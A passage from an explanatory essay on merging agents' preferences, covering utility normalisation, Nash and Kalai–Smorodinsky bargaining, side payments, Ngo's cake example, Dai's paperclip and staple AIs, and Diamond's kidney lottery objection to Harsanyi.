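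Variance normalisation depends less on the extremes. It divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. This also weakens the incentive to exaggerate by rating every option at 0 or 1, because doing so increases the standard deviation. But the calculation needs a probability for each option. If every division of the cake is equally likely, the standard deviations are about 0.289 for Alice and 0.236 for Bob, and maximising the normalised sum gives Alice 0.625 of the cake. If the standard deviations are instead calculated from three equally likely divisions, in which Alice gets all, half or none of the cake, she gets about 0.76. It's hard to see why Alice's share should depend on the probability of divisions that she and Bob are free to accept or reject.

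### Scaling by the value of control

None of these methods accounts for what people bring to the agreement. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, imagines a galactic republic that meets a slug that may own one leaf. Range normalisation would give the republic and the slug equal weight, and a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to the slug.

Armstrong proposes setting each party's 0 at the utility it would have without a deal, and its 1 at the utility it would have if it also controlled the other's decisions. The republic could gain only a leaf from controlling the slug, and scaling that gain up to 1 multiplies the republic's utilities by a huge number. The slug could gain a galaxy from controlling the republic, so normalising divides its utilities by a huge number, and the republic dominates the sum. In the cake problem, either person would get the whole cake by controlling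 the division, so the proposal gives Alice 0.75, as range normalisation does.

Armstrong argues for adding these utilities by considering someone who doesn't know whom they will meet. If you are equally likely to be in Alice's position or Bob's, adding gives you 0.75 or 0.5, an average of 0.625, whereas equalising gives you 0.618 either way. Adding can never give a lower average, because it picks the outcome with the highest total. A commenter replied that people usually know something about their own position. A person who expects to meet either someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing would face an even chance of losing everything or gaining very little.

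That loss follows from another of the commenter's examples. If two people's utilities rise linearly with their resources, and one owns slightly more than the other, Armstrong's rule gives everything to the richer one. The richer person could therefore have to refuse a gift to both of them if it would leave the other person with slightly more. Armstrong accepts that a deal may leave someone worse off than no deal, because a similar deal could favour them next time. This might satisfy traders who meet many partners in varied circumstances, but it's a poor answer to someone who merges once and loses everything.

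### Three bargaining rules

A bargaining rule starts from the attainable pairs of utilities and the disagreement point. Let Alice's and Bob's utilities be U₁ and U₂, and their disagreement utilities d₁ and d₂. Let m₁ and m₂ be the most utility each could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

- Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, maximises the product of their gains, (U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂).
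- Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, give both people the same fraction of their maximum possible gain, so that (U₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (U₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂), and make that fraction as large as possible.
- The egalitarian rule makes the gains themselves equal, so that U₁ − d₁ = U₂ − d₂, and as large as possible. It belongs to a family of rules by Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, that keep the gains in a fixed ratio.

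| Rule | Alice's share of the cake | Her share after doubling Bob's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0 |
| Range-normalised sum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |

Doubling Bob's utilities doubles the Nash product of every division, so the best division stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions also stay the same, because Bob's gain and his maximum gain both double. The egalitarian rule compares the gains directly, so it needs utilities on a common scale.

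The product of utilities has a natural interpretation in terms of percentages, although Armstrong objects that it makes no intrinsic sense. If Alice moved from her Nash share of two-thirds to three-quarters, her gain over disagreement would rise by 12.5%, while Bob's would fall by about 13.4%. No move away from the Nash solution gives one person a percentage increase larger than the other's percentage decrease. These percentages don't depend on the scale used for each person's utility, so the rule can weigh Alice's gain against Bob's loss without a common unit of wellbeing.

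### Why Nash's conditions lead to the product

Nash wanted to know how much two rational people could reasonably expect from a bargain. His answer, in modern terms, rests on four conditions:

- Changing the zero or unit of a person's utilities does not change the outcome.
- No attainable alternative is better for both people.
- If the attainable pairs are symmetrical between the two people, they get equal utilities.
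- If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Arrow's condition of the same name concerns changes in preferences instead.)

The proof uses the freedom to rescale each person's utilities. In the cake problem, the division with the highest product of utilities gives Alice a utility of 2/3 and Bob a utility of about 0.577. Multiplying Alice's utilities by 1.5 and Bob's by about 1.732 makes this division worth 1 to each of them, so the highest attainable product is now 1.

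No attainable pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, Alice and Bob could choose a lottery that gives a small chance of that pair and otherwise gives (1, 1). Near (1, 1), the product changes by almost exactly as much as the sum, so the lottery would raise the product above 1. This contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the pair with the highest product.

All the attainable pairs therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between Alice and Bob and has one side along the line where their utilities add up to 2. If every pair in the square were attainable, the second and third conditions would select (1, 1). Removing the unattainable pairs leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the fourth condition it remains the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives Alice two-thirds of the cake.

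Nash presented the symmetry condition as expressing equal bargaining skill. Someone using it as a fairness principle could instead justify it by saying that people in identical positions have equal claims. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation, but if Bob is a better negotiator than Alice, only the second gives him a reason to accept the outcome.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

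Suppose Alice's doctor forbids her to eat more than two-thirds of the cake. The original Nash division is still available, so the Nash solution doesn't change. It gives Alice her new maximum utility, while Bob gets about 58% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces her share to about 48% of the cake, which gives each of them about 72% of their maximum utility.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that Nash's condition is usually criticised for preventing the solution from responding when removing options changes the balance of bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an older version of this criticism by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought that a person's best attainable outcome could affect what they aspired to. Nash defended the condition by arguing that if two people would choose a bargain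 from a larger set, they should be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the other bargains.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces independence with a monotonicity condition. Suppose the options change so that Bob can get at least as much as before for every utility Alice might have, while Alice's maximum stays the same. Then Bob should not end up with less.

The Nash solution can violate this. In the holiday example, if staying at home is worth 0 to both people, the Nash solution is Bangkok, which is worth 0.75 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. Now suppose Cardiff, which is worth 1 to Alice, rises from 0 to 0.55 for Bob. The product for Cardiff is now 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Bangkok, so the Nash solution moves to Cardiff. Bob then gets 0.55 instead of 0.6 because Cardiff became better for him. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 0.65 before the change and about 0.69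 after it.

Nakamura weakens independence so that it applies only when everyone has equal maximum utilities in both the original problem and the smaller one. Combined with standard conditions, including indifference to scale, this allows a family of rules that work like an arbitrator consulting experts. Each expert expresses each person's utility as a fraction of that person's maximum, then multiplies these fractions together, using exponents as weights. The expert considers various weights and reports a low value if some plausible set of them makes the outcome look bad. The arbitrator accepts the most favourable report.

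A single expert who considers only equal weights reproduces the Nash solution. If the expert takes every set of weights equally seriously, the lowest value always comes from putting all the weight on the person with the smallest fraction, which produces the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An expert who considers weights for Alice between 0.48 and 0.52 gives her about 0.649 of the cake, which is between her shares under those two solutions.

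Nakamura also observes that the criticism of independence loses its force if someone already has a standard for judging outcomes, and that indifference to scale then becomes the questionable condition. The dispute therefore seems to be about what the merged agent should base its choice on. If it is meant to reflect what each person could have held out for, Alice's diet should matter. If it can compare how much the cake is worth to each of them, it has little reason to penalise her for losing options she would not have received anyway.

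### Where the sum and the egalitarian rule agree

Doubling Bob's utilities gave Bob more cake under the sum rule and Alice more under the egalitarian rule. The two rules agree when Bob's utilities are about 1.155 times their original size. Both then give Alice two-thirds of the cake, the same share she gets under the Nash solution.

Garrabrant shows that such a scale exists in general if lotteries are available and everyone can gain at once. He starts from what someone behind a veil of ignorance would need to know: the probability of being each person, and the zero and unit of each person's utilities. Adding utilities requires the probabilities and the units, while maximising the lowest utility requires the zeros and the units. Garrabrant is more hopeful about finding the probabilities and the zeros than the units, so he uses them to choose the units.

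The steps resemble Nash's proof. The first is to find the option with the highest average logarithm of people's gains, which is the Nash solution if everyone has the same probability. Changing a person's unit of utility only adds a constant to the logarithm, so it does not affect the choice. The next step is to rescale everyone's utilities so that this option gives each person 1. No option can then have an average utility above 1, because mixing a little of it into the chosen option would raise the average logarithm. This means no option can raise the lowest utility above 1 either.

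The idea goes back to at least 1969, when the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed choosing weights so that an outcome would be both efficient and equitable in the weighted utilities. In 1981, Menahem Yaari examined how the Nash solution, maximizing the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian rule are related.

Garrabrant first suggested that the scale was almost unique, but corrected this after a commenter's question. With three or more people, other options can also maximise both the sum and the lowest utility on some scale. For example, if one person's utility is very small on the chosen scale and cannot be increased, the lowest utility is the same however the other two divide their gains. Uniqueness returns if everyone must also end up with the same utility.

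Garrabrant treats the result as a reason to make the Nash solution the default when there is no principled way to compare people. The result does remove the choice between two attractive rules. But the weights are known only after someone has found the Nash solution, so they can't explain why it is fair. They also change with the problem, like the weights that fitted equal expected utilities in the holiday example. If a merged agent kept the cake weights, with Bob's 1.155 times Alice's, and each person's utility for a second cake equalled their share of it, the agent would give Bob the whole cake.

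An agent could instead apply the Nash solution separately to each problem. However, Peitler and Schlag prove that the preferences of an agent that satisfies the expected utility conditions cannot lead to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every problem. The conflict arises on flat stretches of the frontier.

### What a minority receives

Suppose Alice and Carol want to go to Cardiff and Bob wants to go to Amsterdam. Each has a utility of 1 for their favourite city and 0 for the other. If they don't reach an agreement, they all stay at home, which also has a utility of 0. If they go to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise, Alice and Carol each have an expected utility of p and Bob has 1 − p.

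With equal weights, the sum is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is highest when Cardiff is certain. Giving Bob a weight above 2 would make Amsterdam certain. The Nash product is p × p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is two-thirds, so Amsterdam has a one-third chance. If the three travel every year and value each trip independently, they could instead go to Amsterdam one year in three.

Extended to three people, the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximises the lowest fraction of a person's largest possible gain. Both rules give each city an even chance, and would still do so if 99 people wanted Cardiff and only Bob wanted Amsterdam. In that case, the Nash solution would give Amsterdam a one in a hundred chance. Of these rules, only the Nash solution gives each city a chance proportional to the number of people who want it.

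Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version for two sides of any size. They use a weighted Nash solution, which raises each side's gain to a power equal to its weight. If there are two options, and disagreement gives each side its worst outcome, the probability of each option equals the weight of the side that wants it. Replacing Alice and Carol with one bargainer of double weight doesn't change the result, because multiplying two identical gains is the same as squaring one.

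The Nash solution does not produce a proportional split when a good compromise exists. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a third option gives each side 0.7, and the Nash solution selects it with certainty whenever each side's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If Bangkok were worth 0.7 to all three travellers, they would go there every time. The sum with equal weights would also select Bangkok, with a total of 2.1 compared with 2 for Cardiff.

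Bob's third also depends on his veto. If Alice and Carol could take him to Cardiff without his consent, the disagreement point would already give them 1 each, and there would be nothing to bargain about.

### The disagreement point and bargaining power

Changing the disagreement point can greatly change how the cake is divided, even when the options stay the same. Suppose Alice would have 0.4 of the cake without an agreement, while Bob would still have none. Her Nash share rises from 0.667 to 0.8. The egalitarian rule now gives her about 0.82 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 0.77. The plain sum still gives her 0.75 because it ignores the disagreement point.

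Alice's extra share may seem fair if she baked that part of the cake, but if she took it before Bob arrived, the extra share rewards her for taking it. If Bob could credibly threaten to destroy her part unless they agreed, the disagreement point would fall back to zero for both. The threat alone would raise his Nash share from a fifth to a third. Nash's original model excludes this situation by assuming that neither person can affect the other's wellbeing without consent. Armstrong proposes distinguishing threats from offers by whether they make the status quo worse or better, but leaves open how to determine the status quo.

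Bob's attitude to risk also affects how much he gets. If his utility were equal to his share, like Alice's, the Nash solution would give him half the cake. With his square-root utility he gets only a third, because the first slices give him most of what he could gain. This makes some sense if his utility function reflects how much he enjoys the cake. If it reflects only his dislike of gambling, he gets less cake for being cautious. The sum and the two other bargaining rules penalise him in the same way.

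Someone building a merged agent may find no natural disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available outcome for each side, doing nothing, and a lottery in which the probability of each side's favourite option equals that side's weight. In the cake problem, the worst outcome gives both zero. If the disagreement point is instead a coin toss for the whole cake, which gives each 0.5, the Nash solution gives Alice about 0.63.

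Using the worst available outcome brings back Abdullah's problem with the rat research. If he starts from the worst score on each view, the product is highest for disease control when there are three applications and for cash when there are four. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore favour taking the worst outcomes only from the Pareto frontier.

Another difficulty is deciding which decisions to treat as one bargain, since this can change the result. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny gives equal weight to two moral theories and has two decisions to make: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a sum of money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory is mostly concerned with where the money goes, and the other with not killing. If Jenny applies the Nash solution to each decision separately, with the worst outcomes as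 the disagreement point, she tosses a coin for each, which scores 0 under each theory on the example's scales. If she treats the two decisions as one bargain, she follows each theory on the issue that matters most to it, which scores 9 under each.

A sum with fixed weights gives the same answer whether Jenny makes the decisions together or separately, as long as neither decision affects the value of the other. The Nash solution can give different answers, so a group that wants its merged agent to follow it has good reason to bargain over the agent's whole policy at the start. The group would then have to foresee every decision the agent might face.

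### Side payments

If people can pay each other, they can often increase their total gain and then share it. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack exchange possessions such as a book, a ball and a pen. Without money, the Nash solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If Bill kept his ball, they would gain 14 and 4, which is a higher total but a lower product (56 instead of 60). If these numbers are amounts of money, Bill can keep the ball and pay Jack 5, so that each gains 9.

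When utility rises linearly with money and everyone has enough to pay, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all maximise the total gain and split it equally. If Alice's and Bob's utilities in the cake example were amounts of money, all three rules would give Alice three-quarters of the cake and have her pay Bob 0.125, leaving each with 0.625.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, gives a more extreme example. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to divide. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, while Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can't pay each other, the Nash solution gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If they can, Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice $500 million.

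One commenter objected that this split gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate, since Alice would get the same amount if her tokens were worth as much as his. The essay's author replied that the gain required Alice's consent as much as Bob's, and that Bob's exchange rate was a matter of luck. If Bob had paid to acquire it, the author would repay his costs before splitting the rest. Another commenter thought that a purely self-interested Alice should expect no more than $1, the most she could get from the tokens herself. Payments make the gains measurable in a common unit, but they don't settle these disagreements about what entitles someone to a share. A dollar may also matter far more to a poor person than to a rich one.

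The payments also have to take place. Peitler and Schlag consider a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists measure consumers' benefit as the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. That benefit is $10,000 for the students and $61,250 for the adults with separate prices, and $2,500 and $80,000 with a single price. The single price has the higher total, and both groups would prefer it if the adults paid the students between $7,500 and $18,750. But usually nobody makes such a payment, and the students lose three-quarters of their benefit. If the groups are equal in size, the range-normalised sum favours the separate prices, because the single price takes away a larger share of the students' range than it adds of the adults'.

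## Testing the weighted sum: a cake to divide and a good that cannot be divided

In the earlier cake problem, Bob got a quarter of the cake under the plain sum only because his first slices were worth more to him than to Alice. In March 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, used a simpler cake problem to argue that a weighted sum is a poor way to merge two agents.

In Ngo's example both people value cake linearly, so each slice is worth as much as the one before. If Alice gets a share x, her utility is x and Bob's is 1 − x. With weights a for Alice and b for Bob, the weighted sum is

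ax + b(1 − x) = b + (a − b)x.

If a is larger than b, giving Alice more of the cake always raises the total, so she gets all of it. If b is larger, Bob gets it all. If the weights are equal, every division has the same total, so the merged agent is indifferent between them.

Ngo finds all three results unsatisfactory. Bob would reject the first, Alice would reject the second, and an indifferent agent might give everything to either of them for the slightest reason. Alice and Bob might want their merged agent to value fairness between them, but Ngo argues that they can't add this value if the agent has to maximise a weighted average of their utilities.

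Two of Harsanyi's premises, Pareto indifference and the independence axiom, together rule out an agent that treats Alice and Bob alike but prefers halving the cake to giving all of it to either person. Half a cake for certain is worth 0.5 to each of them, and so is a coin toss for the whole cake. Both are indifferent between halving and tossing, so by Pareto indifference the agent must be too. Because the agent treats them alike, it considers giving the whole cake to Alice as good as giving it to Bob. By independence, it must then consider the toss exactly as good as either outcome. Halving the cake is therefore no better to the agent than giving it all to one person.

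### When extra cake is worth less and less

One reply to Ngo is that the trouble comes from the linear utilities. Most people gain less from an extra piece of cake the more they already have, and Sen (1974) posed the problem of dividing a cake between such people. If Alice's utility is √x and Bob's is √(1 − x), maximizing the sum does divide the cake between them.

| Alice's share | Sum with linear utilities | Sum with square-root utilities |
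|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Three-quarters | 1 | 1.37 |
| Half | 1 | 1.41 |

With equal weights, half each is best because, at any other division, the person with less would gain more from a crumb than the other would lose. Unequal weights still leave some cake for both. Alice's share is a²/(a² + b²), so she gets four-fifths of the cake if her weight is twice Bob's, and Bob still gets about 1% if her weight is ten times his. Raising Alice's weight from 1 to 1.01 increases her share only from 50% to about 50.5%, whereas with linear utilities it would give her the whole cake.

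An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can therefore divide a cake without valuing fairness. Mongin and Pivato observe that utilitarians have long expected equality to follow from adding up utilities of this shape, and that the standard argument assumes everyone has the same utility function. Suppose an illness halves Bob's enjoyment of any amount of cake, and that his utilities and Alice's are on a common scale. Maximizing the unweighted sum now gives Alice 80% of the cake. Her utility is about 0.89 and Bob's is about 0.22, compared with 0.71 and 0.35 if they had half each. Maximizing the sum means giving each bit of cake to whoever gains the most utility from it, which produces equal shares when people are alike but can make a disadvantage worse when they aren't.

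The merged agent also cannot apply the square roots itself, because it would then overrule preferences that Alice and Bob share, as it did when extra credit for equality sent them to Dublin. Suppose they value cake linearly, but the agent adds up the square roots of their shares. If cutting the cake wasted 2% of it and left each person with 0.49, the agent would value that result at 1.4 and a coin toss for the whole cake at 1. Both people would prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected share of 0.5.

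### Accepting a fair gamble

Another commenter thought that Ngo's example did not take linear utility seriously enough. Someone whose utility really is linear in cake would trade one cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than two. If Alice and Bob have equal power when they merge, and each is equally likely to turn out cheaper to supply with cake, the commenter would have them build an agent that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply.

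For example, suppose Alice and Bob use different bakeries, and each morning one of the two, with equal chances, holds a sale. The agent's daily budget buys 1.2 cakes for the person whose bakery has the sale, or one cake for the other. With equal weights, the agent spends everything at the sale, so Alice and Bob average 0.6 cakes a day each. If it split the budget equally, each would get 0.6 cakes when their bakery has the sale and 0.5 when it doesn't, an average of 0.55, so both do better when the agent doesn't care who gets the cake.

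The commenter accepted that one person may get everything if their cake is always cheaper, but thought Alice and Bob could negotiate the weights before they merge. The agent would also give some cake to both if each extra piece for the same person cost more than the last. The Pareto frontier would then be curved even though the utilities are linear.

Ngo agreed with these points but replied that the approach fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. In the bakery example, Alice and Bob knew the chances in advance. Suppose instead that the two bakeries charge the same when Alice and Bob merge with equal weights, and Bob's bakery later permanently lowers its prices by 1%. From then on, the agent gives Bob every cake and Alice none, because of a change so small that nobody would have thought to bargain over it.

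This is a serious objection to fixing weights once and for all when the frontier is flat, but a much weaker one when the frontier is curved. With square-root utilities, the same price cut would give Bob only about 2% more cake than Alice.

### A coin toss that picks the weights

Even on a flat frontier, Alice and Bob can reach the point they want by tossing a coin before merging, as a commenter proposed for the paperclip and staple agents. With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from the whole cake for Alice (1, 0) to the whole cake for Bob (0, 1). They could build an agent with weights of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob if the coin lands heads, or 1 and 2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, each has an expected utility of 0.5. A biased coin would take them to any other point on the line.

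A commenter used this procedure to defend weighted sums in general. The commenter argued that two AIs that merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, and that they can choose a point on it by bargaining, perhaps with the Nash solution. One set of weights is enough if the frontier curves at that point. If it is flat there, the AIs can toss a coin to choose between two sets. The commenter expected agents with realistic preferences to have curved frontiers and so seldom need the coin.

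In a separate discussion, commenters asked whether coin tosses over weights can reach every point on the frontier. They found an exception where a flat stretch turns smoothly into a curve. The point where the curve begins is optimal only under the weights for the flat stretch, and those weights make every point on the stretch equally good. To select that point, the agent also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the tied option that is best for Alice. This exception does not arise with finitely many outcomes to mix, because the frontier then consists of straight edges and corners, and each corner is the unique best point under some set of weights.

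Ngo had two answers to the coin toss. One was that Harsanyi's theorem calls for a single weighted average of utilities, not a probability distribution over several. This resembles the earlier objection that the resulting agent would not embody the pair's joint preferences. Ngo's point is correct, but it wouldn't trouble two people who only want a fair chance at the cake and don't mind what their procedure is called.

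The other, more practical answer is that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to withdraw from the deal, because the winner's agent will never give the loser any cake. Ngo had earlier complained that the toss gives one person priority indefinitely. Alice and Bob could reduce this priority by tossing a new coin for each cake, but then someone would have a reason to withdraw after every toss.

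How much this matters depends on what the two parties give up when they merge. If Alice and Bob keep their own resources and only promise to obey the agent, the loser can break the promise. Artificial agents might be able to prevent this. One commenter described a procedure in which an AI agrees to let a successor replace it. Both sides monitor the successor's construction, so they know which program it runs. The original AI then hands over its resources and shuts down, which leaves nobody to withdraw. Ngo replied that this helps only if the program contains an explicit utility function that the two sides can merge. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side still doesn't know what it is dealing with.

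Ngo also compared merging to a marriage. If one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's interests, the couple's decisions would be consistent and could lie on the Pareto frontier. But few people would accept this, because a spouse with all the power would have little reason to keep considering the other. Couples therefore tend to divide responsibilities, even if some of their decisions then conflict. For the same reason, Ngo prefers procedures that leave each party with some lasting control. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) find a related limit on averaging in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat agents as probability distributions over outcomes and find that no weighted average of the distributions makes every member strictly better off, but a rule that averages their logarithms can do so if there are at least three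 outcomes.

These answers are about trust and foresight, and they would apply to many agreements that leave one party in control. They don't show that a weighted sum is unfair to people who can foresee their options and enforce their agreement. For such people, the linear cake is a problem only because the frontier is flat, and a coin toss or an agreed tie-breaking rule solves it.

### Two AIs that each need most of the universe

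Wei Dai described a case with two AIs and a good that, unlike Alice and Bob's cake, cannot be divided. He had suggested on a mailing list, in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), that AIs might cooperate more efficiently by merging than by trading. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but then have to make sure that their managers act in the owners' interests. Two AIs could instead build a third that maximised a weighted average of their utilities, check its design once, and transfer everything they owned to it.

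Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two AIs that would refuse this offer. One has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function, but for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or by taking half of the universe each.

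Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of reaching the 60% threshold if it pursued only paperclips, and an 88% chance if it pursued only staples.

| What the merged AI does | Paperclip AI's expected utility | Staple AI's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Pursues staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Makes half of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between the first two | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

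With equal weights, the merged AI pursues paperclips. If the staple AI knows this and has any chance of success on its own, it will refuse to merge. If the staple AI's weight is more than about 1.023 times the paperclip AI's, the merged AI pursues only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses. At exactly that ratio, the merged AI is indifferent between paperclips, staples and any lottery over the two. No weights make it prefer the coin toss, which may be the only arrangement that both AIs would accept.

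Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory might refuse to merge into another such AI but agree to merge into one that violates those standards. On this view, decision theory was designed for individuals and is inadequate for agents that represent groups.

The refusal depends on what the AIs know. If they merged before learning which goal was more likely to succeed, each might expect about an even chance that the merged AI would pursue its goal, and a plain sum could be acceptable to both. In the online discussion of Harsanyi's theorem and CEV, one commenter similarly thought that people could accept an AI that would leave some of them worse off if nobody could predict who would lose. Another replied that the losers would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew every detail of the AI's design, because otherwise people would have a reason to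 study the design and try to shut the AI down if they found that they would lose.

The AIs could also toss the coin before they merge, as Alice and Bob could with their cake. Alice and Bob can each have half a cake without using chance, but the AIs can both get something only through a lottery, so their case is a better test of whether a merged agent can value chances. However, goals that count 59% of the universe as a total failure are very odd. One commenter was content for agents with such all-or-nothing goals to lose out, and expected that people who had time to reflect wouldn't have them. But the same difficulty arises with ordinary preferences when the thing people want can't be divided.

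### One kidney and two patients

Suppose Alice and Bob both need a kidney, only one is available, and they have equal claims to it. Segal uses this case in *Randomization and Fairness* to illustrate Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. Each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

| | Alice gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
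| Bob's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent between the three options. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the agent should prefer the toss. Giving the kidney to Alice for certain leaves Bob with no chance, while the toss gives him what Diamond called a "fair shake".

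No agent that maximises expected utility can prefer the toss to both of the certain outcomes. If V is the value that the agent assigns to each option, then

V(toss) = ½V(Alice gets it) + ½V(Bob gets it),

and the average of two numbers can't be greater than both of them. This is true whatever values the agent assigns, so changing the weights doesn't help, and neither does replacing the weighted sum with another way of valuing outcomes. The argument does assume that "Bob gets the kidney" is the same outcome whether he wins it in a toss or a doctor simply picks him.

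This result still allows such agents to prefer a gamble to a middling outcome, but not to the best outcome the gamble might produce. A commenter on Ngo's example imagined someone whose utility is the square of the money they have. This person prefers an even chance of $2 or nothing, with an expected utility of 2, to $1 for certain, with a utility of 1. Ngo pointed out that the outcomes being mixed are $2 and nothing, and that the person would rather have $2 for certain, which has a utility of 4.

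Mongin and Pivato show that dropping the independence axiom may not be enough to make the agent prefer the toss. They consider a weaker principle, statewise dominance, which in the version that matters here holds that two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, Alice gets the kidney under both the toss and a certain award to her. If it lands tails, the toss gives the kidney to Bob, which an agent that treats the two patients alike regards as equally good. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the toss and the certain award. Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, therefore see the common judgement in favour of lotteries as a problem for axiomatic arguments for utilitarianism and similar views in general, not just for Harsanyi's.

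### Why people draw lots

The judgement is an old one. Segal quotes a play by Euripides in which Clytemnestra learns that her husband Agamemnon means to sacrifice their daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. She tells him it would have been fair to draw lots to decide whose daughter would die. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the people in the boat should have drawn lots, because this puts those with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". Epstein and Segal add that a lottery can spare a society from "playing God" when lives are at stake.

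Only the appeal to an equal footing conflicts with a weighted sum. An agent that maximises the sum can still recommend a lottery to keep officials from taking bribes or favouring their friends, because corruption makes people worse off. It can also recommend one because patients would resent a doctor's choice more than bad luck, as long as the resentment affects their utilities. But it can't prefer the toss when the toss's only advantage is that it gives Bob the same chance as Alice.

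According to Mongin and Pivato, Sen argued in 1970 that Diamond's example is compelling only if we can compare Alice's and Bob's levels of utility, which a sum does not require. Suppose the kidney would raise Alice from 0 to 1 and Bob from 5 to 6. Their gains are still equal, so the sum is still the same whoever gets the kidney, but someone who cared about equality would probably give it to Alice without a toss. Sen's point limits Diamond's objection if the toss is meant to equalise how well people can expect to do. It matters less if Alice and Bob have equal claims for another reason, such as having joined the waiting list on the same day, because equal chances can then be fair even if nobody can say which of them is better off.

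### Harsanyi's reply and Sen's defence of Diamond

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. He argued that if the independence axiom binds individuals, it also binds societies, and that people who act for others have a duty to follow "if anything higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) again argued that the axioms of expected utility are inescapable for policy decisions.

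In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen accepted that public decisions might call for higher standards, but asked why the independence axiom should count as one. A rule that also considers how fairly a society allocates goods might be the higher standard. Sen thought Harsanyi had largely missed Diamond's concern that an ethical assessment of a policy may depend on the fairness of the process as well as on the outcomes. Mongin and Pivato agree that Harsanyi's appeal to rationality begs the question, since people can use Diamond's example to test whether the axioms really are requirements of rationality. Sen's defence seems right, but it shows only that the axiom needs an argument when it applies to groups. It gives someone who sees no value in equal chances no reason to change their mind.

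Harsanyi also argued that tossing a coin has no moral value. In Segal's summary, a lottery does not produce an equal allocation, because one person ends up with the good and the other with nothing. It also does not spare anyone a difficult decision, because whoever tosses the coin can ignore the result. The first point is true of outcomes, but Diamond's complaint was about chances. The second seems fair as a warning to decision-makers, although a public draw can make the result hard to ignore.

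Harsanyi also argued that even if randomness were morally valuable, accidents of birth and later life already provide plenty of it. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Mongin and Pivato connect this to his impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being Alice or Bob. If Alice is certain to get the kidney, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it by turning out to be Alice. If a coin toss decides, the observer's chance is still 50%, whoever they turn out to be, so the toss adds nothing from the observer's position.

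But the argument works only for someone who does not yet know who they are. When the doctors decide, Bob knows that he is Bob, and a rule that gives the kidney to Alice gives him no chance. The same appeal to nature could excuse almost any favouritism. For example, a country could send only green-eyed people to war and answer their complaints by saying that everyone once had a chance of being born with brown eyes.

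Harsanyi imagined a government that could use genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random, to show that valuing lotteries leads to odd policies. Epstein and Segal agree that this would be no better than accepting nature's allocation, but they deny that Diamond's view requires it. They argue that once nature has distributed the genes, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, so there is no reason to hold a second lottery. They also repeat Sen's reply to Harsanyi that a utilitarian has no objection to the policy either, because shuffling the same genes among the same number of people leaves total utility unchanged.

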